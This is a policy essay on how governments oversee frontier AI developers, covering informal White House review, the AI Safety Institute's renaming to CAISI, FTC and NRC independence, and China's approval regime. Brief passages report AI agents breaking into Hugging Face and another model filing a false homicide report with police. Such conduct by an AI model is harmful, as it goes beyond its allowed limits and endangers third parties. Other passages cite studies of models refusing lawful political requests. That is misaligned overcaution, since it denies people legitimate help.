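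His two roles also give companies a reason to be less candid. A developer that promptly reports a jailbreak gives Michael the kind of information that preceded the order against Anthropic, but staying silent risks punishment for late notification. A company might still report, but published rules on what happens after a report would make that decision much easier.

### How a request comes to work like an order

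Jawboning is effective when refusing costs a company more than complying. Suppose officials ask Larch, the invented developer from earlier, to delay a model for two weeks. Let D be the cost of the delay, q the chance that a refusal leads to a formal sanction, and S the cost of that sanction. If Larch cares only about money, it will comply whenever:

**D < qS**

If the delay costs $40 million and an export order would cost $1 billion, Larch should comply whenever it thinks the chance of an order is above 4 percent. The government has spent nothing and has issued no decision that a court could review.

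The sanction's legal strength hardly matters in this calculation. Larch may be confident that a judge would eventually strike down an export order, but it would still lose sales while its model was offline. A sanction on one company also influences others, since each revises its own estimate of q. Michael's interview probably raised those estimates further. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, similarly attributes compliance to developers' likely judgement that resistance would cost them more.

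A licensing law would give officials an explicit power to refuse approval, which the voluntary system lacks, but it could give them less discretion in other respects.

| | Licence under a well-drafted law | Voluntary review as it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Published in the law or in rules | Classified or unpublished |
| Refusal | A written decision with reasons | A request, possibly by telephone |
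| Record | An official file that a court can examine | Whatever the participants happened to keep |
| Appeal | A court can review the decision | No formal decision exists to appeal |

Suppose Larch's founder suspects that officials delayed the model because he criticized the president. Under the licensing law, he can compare the written reasons with the published standard and with the treatment of Larch's rival. Under voluntary review, his only evidence is his memory of a phone call, and the officials can reply that Larch chose to wait and cite its press release thanking the government for its help.

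The free-speech rule in *Vullo* might help him, but not reliably. Courts looking for coercion consider factors such as an official's tone, his authority over the company and any mention of bad consequences. Michael's remarks would be useful evidence on the last point. But Larch would also have to show that the officials were targeting protected speech, and a request to hold back a model that is good at hacking seems mainly about security. The claim would be much stronger if they had asked Larch to change the model's political answers. Larch's customers would have to prove that the government, not Larch, caused the delay, which is the same difficulty that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

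The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes compulsory approval of AI models, but it considers the voluntary process worse in some ways than actual licensing. It calls the process a "licensing system in disguise" and argues that even a body like the FDA has to base its decisions on specific technical risks, publish its reasoning and allow appeals. In a later article, it says that Michael's remarks could be read as jawboning and warns that any administration could use the same discretion against a company whose models it considers "too woke" or a source of misinformation.

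Cato overstates two points. It concludes from the Fable episode that companies which avoid the tests will face retaliation, but by its own account Anthropic cooperated with government testers. It is more worrying that cooperating did not protect the company. Cato also says that a company cannot turn to the courts. That is nearly true of an informal request, but Anthropic did obtain an injunction against some of the Pentagon's formal measures. A formal licence gives a developer legal protections only if the legislature includes them. The encryption rules in *Bernstein* required licences but denied applicants an appeal to a court.

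Conner's article for the Center for American Progress describes how officials could abuse the choice of trusted partners. They might give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. They might also delay one developer while letting through a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened. If either did, those harmed might never find out, because officials publish neither the list of partners nor the criteria for joining it.

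This criticism comes from people with different political views. A June post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as involuntary licensing in practice. Conner nevertheless accepts that the government's action on Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

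### The case for informal review

The best argument for the White House's review is that defenders need early access to models that find software flaws. After release, attackers can use these models too. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. Getting the model a few weeks early lets defenders do some of that work first. Mowshowitz strongly dislikes the improvised process but agrees that defenders need a head start.

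There was also evidence of real danger by summer. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents involving its own models. If the government had waited for Congress to define "covered frontier model", it might have had no review process during these incidents.

Because the review is informal, officials can respond to a new ability within days and drop a restriction that turns out to be pointless. De Mooy explains that a fixed legal threshold based on computing power would work poorly because developers can keep a training run just below it, more efficient methods make it out of date, and cheap additional training can give a model new abilities without crossing it. It is better to test what the model can do, and it makes sense to keep some of the questions secret so that developers don't train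 for the test and attackers don't learn from it.

The delays have also been fairly short. OpenAI's 13-day delay did it some harm, but a traditional licensing agency could easily take longer. And because the review rests on an executive order, a later president can end it quickly, whereas a licensing agency would acquire staff, a budget and allies in Congress that would make it harder to abolish. Someone who takes seriously Ball's prediction that regulators will grow has a reason to prefer the current review, provided it stays temporary.

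These arguments make a good case for early access and the ability to act fast, but a much weaker one for withholding the reasons afterwards. The government could have published what it asked for, and why, a month after the event without delaying OpenAI's launch. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, blames a lack of preparation for what he calls an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS). He thinks the administration had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts it needed.

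De Mooy considers pre-release review reasonable, and her proposals would preserve most of its speed. The government would publish the types of ability that lead to a review but keep the tests classified. For decades it did something similar with encryption, publishing the key lengths that brought a product under export controls while keeping its assessment methods secret. A developer would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. If the review period ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and stated their grounds.

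## How the Trump administration redirected three federal agencies

De Mooy proposes a right to appeal to another authority, but this protects a developer only if that authority can disagree with the White House. Congress long tried to secure this freedom by protecting agency leaders from dismissal without cause. In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration tightened its control over two agencies whose leaders had that protection, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It also gave a new mission to the AI Safety Institute, whose leaders never had that protection.

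### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, in the same week as the president's executive order on AI. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The institute could not order a developer to do anything. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute started with $10 million, Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed formal agreements with it that August.

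Congress had not passed a law creating the institute. Paul Winfree, who had worked on budget and domestic policy in the first Trump administration, complained in National Review that the institute had no authorisation "to receive funding or even exist" (*How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*). He said the Biden administration had taken the institute's $10 million from a fund for modernising government technology, and he suspected that the institute was also benefiting from $337 million meant for rural broadband. AI companies had just asked Congress to make the institute permanent, which Winfree called "classic regulatory capture".

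The institute had no statute of its own, as Winfree said, but Congress had given NIST general authority to study AI and develop voluntary standards, which covered much of the institute's work. Testing a model with its developer's consent also requires far less legal authority than blocking its release. The lack of a statute mattered more later, because a new commerce secretary could change the institute's mission without asking Congress.

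Kelly left in February 2025. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The table compares the institute's earlier work, much of it listed by NIST, with the tasks the department gave CAISI.

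| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests before release, some jointly with Britain's institute | Unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Guidance | Draft guidelines for developers | Guidelines on security and help with voluntary industry standards |
| Foreign models | Not a main goal | Assess rival countries' models for back doors and "malign foreign influence" |
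| Work abroad | Hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and seek American dominance of technical standards |

Much of the testing programme survived. According to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI safeguards, welcomed the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised to free innovators from national security standards while keeping their products secure by those standards.

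The word "demonstrable" probably matters more than the new name. Testers can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code, but they would find it much harder to demonstrate that it might one day deceive the people supervising it. A director who wanted to ignore that danger could say it fell outside the centre's focus.

Lutnick's list contains no task concerning ideological bias in American models, but *WIRED* had already reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a new research agreement that made reducing "ideological bias" a priority and dropped references to AI safety and fairness. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House then asked CAISI to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but the government handles the political slant of American models elsewhere, mainly through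 federal purchasing rules and the FTC.

CAISI still tests models for the Commerce Department, but the June 2026 order on new models let the director of the National Security Agency decide which of those qualify for review.

It is hard to call any of this executive capture, because no law had given the institute a purpose for Lutnick to replace. Lutnick also announced the change publicly, so voters knew who was responsible. Winfree had urged Congress not to write the institute into law because he feared that industry would control it. But without a law, the next secretary could redirect it with a press release.

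### Control of the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces laws against unfair competition and "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and Congress gave it much stronger protection. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and no more than three can come from one party. By statute, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

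President Trump first limited the commissioners' freedom without removing anyone. In February 2025 he signed Executive Order 14215, which required independent agencies to submit significant regulations for White House review before publishing them. It also barred officials from presenting an interpretation of the law as the government's position if it contradicted the president's or the attorney general's. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy.

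A month later Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct or neglect. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a wider campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered her reinstatement, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had upheld removal protections for FTC commissioners. An appeals court declined to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court suspended it while considering the case. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three.

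In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, and that the FTC uses executive powers when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. He argued that a president can be responsible for how officials use such powers only if he can dismiss them at will. The Court therefore held the for-cause rule unconstitutional and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

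Roberts also argued that an agency protected from the president is still exposed to politics and tends to become more obedient to Congress. He took this partly from a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now on the Court and joined the dissent. The argument resembles Dean Ball's story about a safety agency that bends to legislators. But hundreds of legislators from rival parties can't easily agree on a favour to ask for, whereas a president can give an order alone. Roberts is more convincing on accountability. If a president can dismiss regulators, voters know whom to punish for what the regulators do. That works less well when officials disguise a political decision as a technical finding, which is the danger Whelan identified at the FDA.

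Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the Constitution never mentions removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress has created independent agencies since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects its reasoning to reach dozens of commissions with similar powers. Several questions remain open:

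- The Court said its reasoning did not necessarily apply to the Federal Reserve, because of that institution's distinct history.
- It did not decide whether a president may freely dismiss judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court.
- It did not explicitly address lower officials whom agency heads appoint, which could matter a great deal to the scientists and administrators below a politically appointed leader.
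- It did not define the outer limits of executive power, and noted that an earlier case had distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature".

If Congress created an AI body that only tested models and published the results, it might be able to protect that body's leaders from dismissal. CAISI does roughly this work, but Congress has never protected anyone there. *Slaughter* would almost certainly apply to a commission that could license models or order their withdrawal.

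### Ideological bias as consumer deception

In the summer of 2026 the FTC proposed to treat some political choices in AI design as consumer fraud. In a December 2025 executive order, the president had told it to publish a policy on state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* quotes the order's requirement that the policy "must explain" when the FTC Act overrides such laws. The president had thus decided that the Act overrides some of these laws before the commission examined the question.

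The FTC argued that people expect AI systems to aim for objectivity and accuracy. A company that distorts its system's answers to serve an ideological goal, without telling customers, may therefore break the law against deceptive practices. The two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, voted to seek comments on the proposal. Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the responses would help produce a final policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI.

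The case for the policy is strongest when a developer deceives its customers about political bias. Suppose Larch, the invented developer from earlier, advertises its chatbot as politically neutral but has secretly trained it to praise one party's candidates. Customers who paid for a neutral product did not get one, and consumer law can deal with that without any theory about how models work.

The proposal covered much more than false advertising. *The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects that developers have no neutral, unaltered model to depart from. A newly trained language model imitates patterns in text and is of little practical use until its developer trains it further, partly on people's judgements about which answers are better.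 Every usable model therefore reflects choices about what a good answer is. "Accuracy" has a clear meaning for an individual fact in an answer but not for the behaviour of a whole model.

The three groups found the proposal's examples even more troubling. The proposal warned about developers who correct supposed "historical injustices" or pursue "so-called 'equity'", aims the administration associates with its opponents. It allowed companies to use a prominent disclaimer, but the groups argued that officials would be compelling speech if they decided when a disclaimer was good enough. They compared the policy to making a newspaper print a permanent warning if an agency thought ideology had affected its reporting. They added that a later commission could use the same authority against a model's answers about vaccines or climate change.

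This is close to the censorship David Sacks predicted a future department of AI would impose, except that it relies on a consumer law far older than AI and came from the administration he had advised. It also weakens the claim that a narrow safety law would be the main route to political control of models, because even "deceptive", an ordinary commercial term with a long legal history, could be stretched for that purpose.

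The policy would also have given the FTC a role in the administration's fight with the states. The commission said Colorado's AI law appeared to force companies to alter their models for ideological reasons. The law required precautions against algorithmic discrimination but, as Tech Policy Press points out, did not expressly demand such changes. Colorado has since repealed and replaced it.

The dismissals may have affected the outcome of the 2–0 vote. If Slaughter and Bedoya had still held their seats and voted no, the proposal would have failed on a tie, unless the president had filled the fifth seat with another supporter. They could at least have published a dissent, which would have given courts and companies an official account of the proposal's flaws.

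### The demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC's other major AI project is much easier to defend as ordinary consumer protection. On 30 September 2026 a senior official told Reuters that the commission was investigating the whole industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that tests AI models. According to CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, the official said that Ferguson had worried about the companies even before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and that the hack made the matter more urgent.

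Two weeks later the commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 26 October the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but would not name them.

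By early November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company. But an investigation burdens a company before anyone has proved anything. Anthropic warned in the papers for its stock market listing that the probe could be expensive and force changes to the design of its models. It also expected continued "disproportionate" scrutiny from the government. A company has to disclose such risks to investors, though Anthropic also benefits from portraying itself as a target.

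#### The case for the investigation

The incidents were real, and some harmed or endangered people who had never agreed to take part in a test. Besides the Hugging Face attack, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false homicide report in July. If a company tells customers that its agents stay within set limits, and they don't, the claim may be deceptive. That would explain why the FTC also asked for marketing materials, a request reported in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

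Ferguson thinks a developer should answer for what its agents do. Companies have sometimes said their agents escaped human control, but he says the records show that the systems were following instructions. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody blames the tool. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that he wants to use existing law and suggested extending to AI the approach the FTC takes with companies that conceal data breaches. He is surely right that calling an agent "rogue" shouldn't excuse its developer. But his description is less helpful when an agent pursues an authorised goal by a method nobody expected, because the instruction then explains only part of what went wrong.

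This looks like a reversal for Ferguson, though it can fit with his earlier position. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews, and by the end of 2025 the commission under his leadership had cancelled that penalty. He objected to punishing Rytr because its customers might have misused its product, before anyone had shown real harm. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, traces the change to the events of summer 2026. In the 2026 cases, by contrast with Rytr, the developers' own agents had broken into other people's systems.

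The FTC had also used its information powers on AI companies before, under leaders of both parties. Lina Khan's commission ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and three cloud companies to explain their investments and partnerships (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). Under Ferguson, it asked seven companies about their chatbots' effects on children (Axios, 2025, *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*). Axios did not name Anthropic among them. Eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws on the day the commission sent its 2026 demands. The commission would have been harder to defend if it had ignored the summer's incidents.

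#### The case for suspicion

Ferguson's second job is the best reason for doubt. In early October the president named him one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, alongside the Pentagon's Emil Michael. The leaders report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Ferguson therefore helps set White House AI policy alongside an official who has publicly discussed ways of keeping AI companies in line, while also directing an investigation into those companies. This could affect how a company answers a request from the task force even if he never receives an improper order.

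The inclusion of METR may also make developers hesitate to give outside evaluators full access, because everything an evaluator learns could end up in a government case against the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI used METR to examine safety incidents, so its files are an obvious place to look for evidence.

A company that suspects retaliation has some protection. The FTC needs a court order to enforce a civil investigative demand, and in August 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the commission's demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticised Elon Musk's social network X, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's speech. Anthropic would have a weaker case because the FTC also pursued its largest rival and the incidents give the commission a good reason to ask questions.

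The public evidence so far suggests that the investigation is legitimate but that the official leading it is too close to the White House. The investigation would look more political if the FTC settled with OpenAI on easy terms while pursuing Anthropic for the same conduct, or if it dropped the matter after a company agreed to something unrelated to consumers.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

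People who want governments to license frontier models often point to nuclear power, as Anthropic did in its safety roadmap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and can shut them down. Congress created it in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC's five commissioners had the same for-cause protection from removal as those of the FTC.

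On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Applicants pay the NRC by the hour for its reviews, and the order limited those fees to enforce its deadlines. It also called for a faster route for reactor designs that the Defense or Energy departments had already tested, and for staff cuts, though it allowed more people to work on licensing.

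The president had a serious argument for licensing reactors faster. According to the order, only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The commission's caution harms public health if it keeps coal plants running. Congress had also told the NRC in a 2024 law to license reactors efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, and it is a president's job to push a slow agency to follow the law.

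Another part of the order is harder to defend. The NRC's radiation rules assume that any dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Scientists do disagree about whether this holds at very low doses. But the order called the model flawed when it told the commission to reconsider using it, and so gave the commission an answer to the scientific question it was supposed to study. By Whelan's distinction, a president may decide how much risk the country should accept for cheaper electricity, but not how much risk a given dose creates.

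Three weeks later the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, by email, without giving a cause. Trump had appointed him in 2020, Biden had made him chairman, and his term ran until 2029. Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to existing law. In July Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, announced her resignation. That month, citing anonymous sources, E&E News reported that a representative of the president's cost-cutting team had told the commission's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" designs that the Energy or Defense departments had tested.

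If the report is accurate, the remark is strong evidence of capture that loosens safety. An agency that must approve whatever another department has tested no longer makes the finding Congress assigned it. The departments involved also want the reactors built, so the arrangement would partly restore the conflict of interest that Congress removed in 1974. Faster licensing alone is much weaker evidence. The NRC's staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming ahead of schedule in December 2025, but a quicker review may be worse or just better organised. Outsiders may not find out which for decades, because serious reactor accidents are so rare.

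That delay makes a safety agency an easy target for this kind of pressure. When a president weakens a safety review, the applicant is pleased, and the people who live near the reactor may never know about the change. A frontier AI regulator would have the same problem if its staff learned that certain developers were expected to pass.

### What legal independence was worth

Statutory protection did not keep Hanson in office for even a day, and it gave Slaughter little more than grounds to sue. The statutes clearly prohibited both dismissals at the time. The ruling in *Slaughter* has since removed the legal doubt about such dismissals at agencies of this type. The dissenting justices named the NRC among the agencies whose heads a president could now dismiss without cause, according to DLA Piper (2026). They also named the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Chemical Safety Board, so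 the change affects a large part of American safety regulation.

The Federal Reserve fared better in *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day as *Slaughter*. Five of the nine justices refused to let the president remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continued. They thought the government was unlikely to win. Talking Points Memo reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, wrote that the two rulings were in "serious tension" and asked how history could support "both a categorical rule and a carveout". A new AI agency could not claim the Federal Reserve's exception because it would have no comparable history.

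Central banks also provide much of the best evidence from other countries. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compares the laws governing central banks in 72 countries. Among industrial countries, those whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no clear difference, but inflation was higher where the head of the bank lost the job more often. Legal protection seems to help mainly where governments already obey the law. The finding may not fully apply to AI regulation, because inflation is easy to measure every month, so people soon notice when a central bank gives in to politicians.

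Japan's experience with nuclear power is closer to the problem of catastrophic risk. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, the country's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. In 2012, a commission appointed by parliament concluded that the utilities had captured their regulators and called the accident man-made. Japan then created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority with protected commissioners. This is good evidence that a safety regulator should not answer to the people promoting the technology, but weaker evidence that legal independence is sufficient, since Japan changed its safety standards and much of its politics at the same time.

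Congress still has some ways to limit a president's control of a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority for important decisions. With seats divided between the parties, a supermajority rule would let the minority party block those decisions, unless the president had left its seats empty. A high enough minimum would prevent two loyalists from acting alone, as the FTC's remaining commissioners did on the issue of ideological bias.

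Both rules would make deadlock more common. If Congress requires developers to get the commission's approval before releasing a model, deadlock keeps the model off the market, but if Congress lets them release it unless the commission objects, deadlock lets a dangerous model through.

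## China's approval system for generative AI

A company generally needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The CAC also censors the country's internet, so the same officials decide whether a model is safe and what it may tell people about politics.

### The 2023 Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company can develop a model and use it internally without following them.

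Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official set of national ideals. One clause forbids content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image, as well as content that promotes terrorism or is obscene. Other clauses cover discrimination, copyright and privacy, as do safety rules in many democracies.

Under the approval requirement in Article 17, services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Measures don't define this phrase, which comes from older internet rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that the phrase already determined who had to file under a 2022 regulation on the algorithms behind news feeds and short videos. Whether a service must file therefore depends on its political reach. A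 company doesn't have to file for a very capable model that it uses only in its own laboratories, but it probably does for a weak chatbot offered to the public.

An earlier draft required every provider to apply for an assessment before serving the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final text is narrower, though perhaps not in practice. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that officials generally apply the filing requirement to all public-facing generative AI.

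The second filing that Chinese officials usually require for generative models is in practice a licence, although "filing" suggests a notification. The older algorithm filing is largely a formality. In the much harder second filing, officials test the model directly over several rounds. The local CAC office then forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.

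### The test, step by step

The current test comes from a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which take the test themselves, helped to draft the standard, as did a research institute of the police ministry. The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups.

| Group | Types | Examples |
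|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine, finance or automatic control |

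The provider first checks the training data. It samples each source before collection and rejects it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content in the first four groups. It samples again after collection and filters everything that remains. It also builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly.

Next, the provider writes three banks of questions and tests the model on samples from them.

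| Test | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model give safe answers? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Does it refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The third test's questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model that refuses 16 of 300 permitted questions fails, so a developer can't pass by making it silent about politics. The model's answers must also avoid harming the national image, so the developer has to teach it acceptable things to say.

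The 90 percent mark protects poorly against rare but severe dangers. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on each type of risk in the first two groups and 20 on each type in the others. A model could therefore fail every question about one danger and lose at most 2.5 percentage points. Such a failure is unacceptable for instructions that could kill thousands of people, though it may be tolerable for rude remarks about a region.

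The 90 percent mark appears in the main text of the standard, but the question banks and the two refusal rates appear in an appendix marked "for reference". Officials have also asked for far more questions than the written minimum. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC wanted companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. The 70,000 figure is 35 times the minimum in today's standard. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the party, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*.

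### Registrations and delays

The number of approved services grew from 302 at the end of 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*) to 748 a year later (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by 31 October 2026 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). By then, another 955 applications that use an already approved model had completed a simpler local registration. These totals count services, not models or companies (ABC Color, *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*, 2026).

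The CAC's notices list only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate or an average wait. The repeated rounds of testing suggest that some companies wait a long time. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* describes agencies that coach developers for the test, which also suggests long waits.

More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by the end of June 2026, so the approval system has not prevented mass adoption. This weakens David Sacks's warning about American models waiting in a queue, since Chinese chatbots also have to wait for approval. But a Chinese developer can train a model and use it for research while waiting for permission to offer it to the public.

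After approval, providers must still explain their training data to inspectors on request, and officials can order a service to suspend operations. In the first phase of a 2026 clean-up campaign, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The law firm's summary doesn't separate political violations from fraud or pornography.

### How much Chinese models censor

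In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five foreign ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

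When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No foreign model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some of those answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

The censorship is concentrated in a few subjects, so most users would seldom notice it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused less than 3 percent of requests across a broad range of social topics, fewer than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did.

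A newer experiment better isolates the political element. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing little except the place names. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China and 24.0 percent of those set abroad. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in China.

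The models were especially likely to refuse to help people organise, even in support of the government. They refused 53.7 percent of requests to mobilise people on the government's side, compared with 23.6 percent of requests to express support for it. This fits the legal trigger, which specifically names the capacity for "social mobilization". It also fits older research showing that censors on Chinese social media tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

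In Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and abroad shrank by about 42 percentage points, partly because the models evaded more questions without openly refusing them, for instance by directing users to official channels. Evasion is harder to detect than refusal, so an audit that counts only refusals will miss some of the censorship.

### How much of this regulation explains

Neither study shows that regulation caused the refusals, as both acknowledge, but Pan and Xu tested some other explanations. If Chinese training text were the whole cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The two groups of models behaved much more alike on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes weak technology or general caution an unlikely explanation.

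ChatGLM, the least censored of the four Chinese models, came out before the Measures took effect. This suggests that the Measures may have increased censorship, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins may explain the difference. The CAC's reports are more direct evidence. Pan and Xu quote its account of a 2025 campaign in which companies including 360 improved their blocking of "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

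Some of the effect has causes other than the approval system. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, American models also refused 22.9 percent of requests that concerned China and none of the requests set abroad. If that difference roughly measures the caution any developer might show, it leaves about 39 points of the Chinese models' 62-point gap unexplained. Training data could account for part of the rest. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it tested, and Fortune (2026) reports research on how Chinese propaganda gets into training data that developers elsewhere may use. Influence through training data is still government influence, but it would continue if China abolished its approval system.

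Regulation probably causes a large part of the gap, though nobody has measured how large. It may also make companies censor more than the state would. The Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Three of the four reliably classified such criticism as non-mobilising when the researchers asked them to, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their refusals. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may be acting out of caution, because an answer that offends the regulator would hurt them more than an unnecessary refusal. Developers elsewhere would have the same incentive if a regulator punished the two errors so unequally.

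### Where the discretion lies

The five questions about any safety law give these answers for China.

| Question | China's system |
|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, in practice nearly all public chatbots |
| What counts as a dangerous risk? | 31 types, including harm to the national image and "other content prohibited by laws" |
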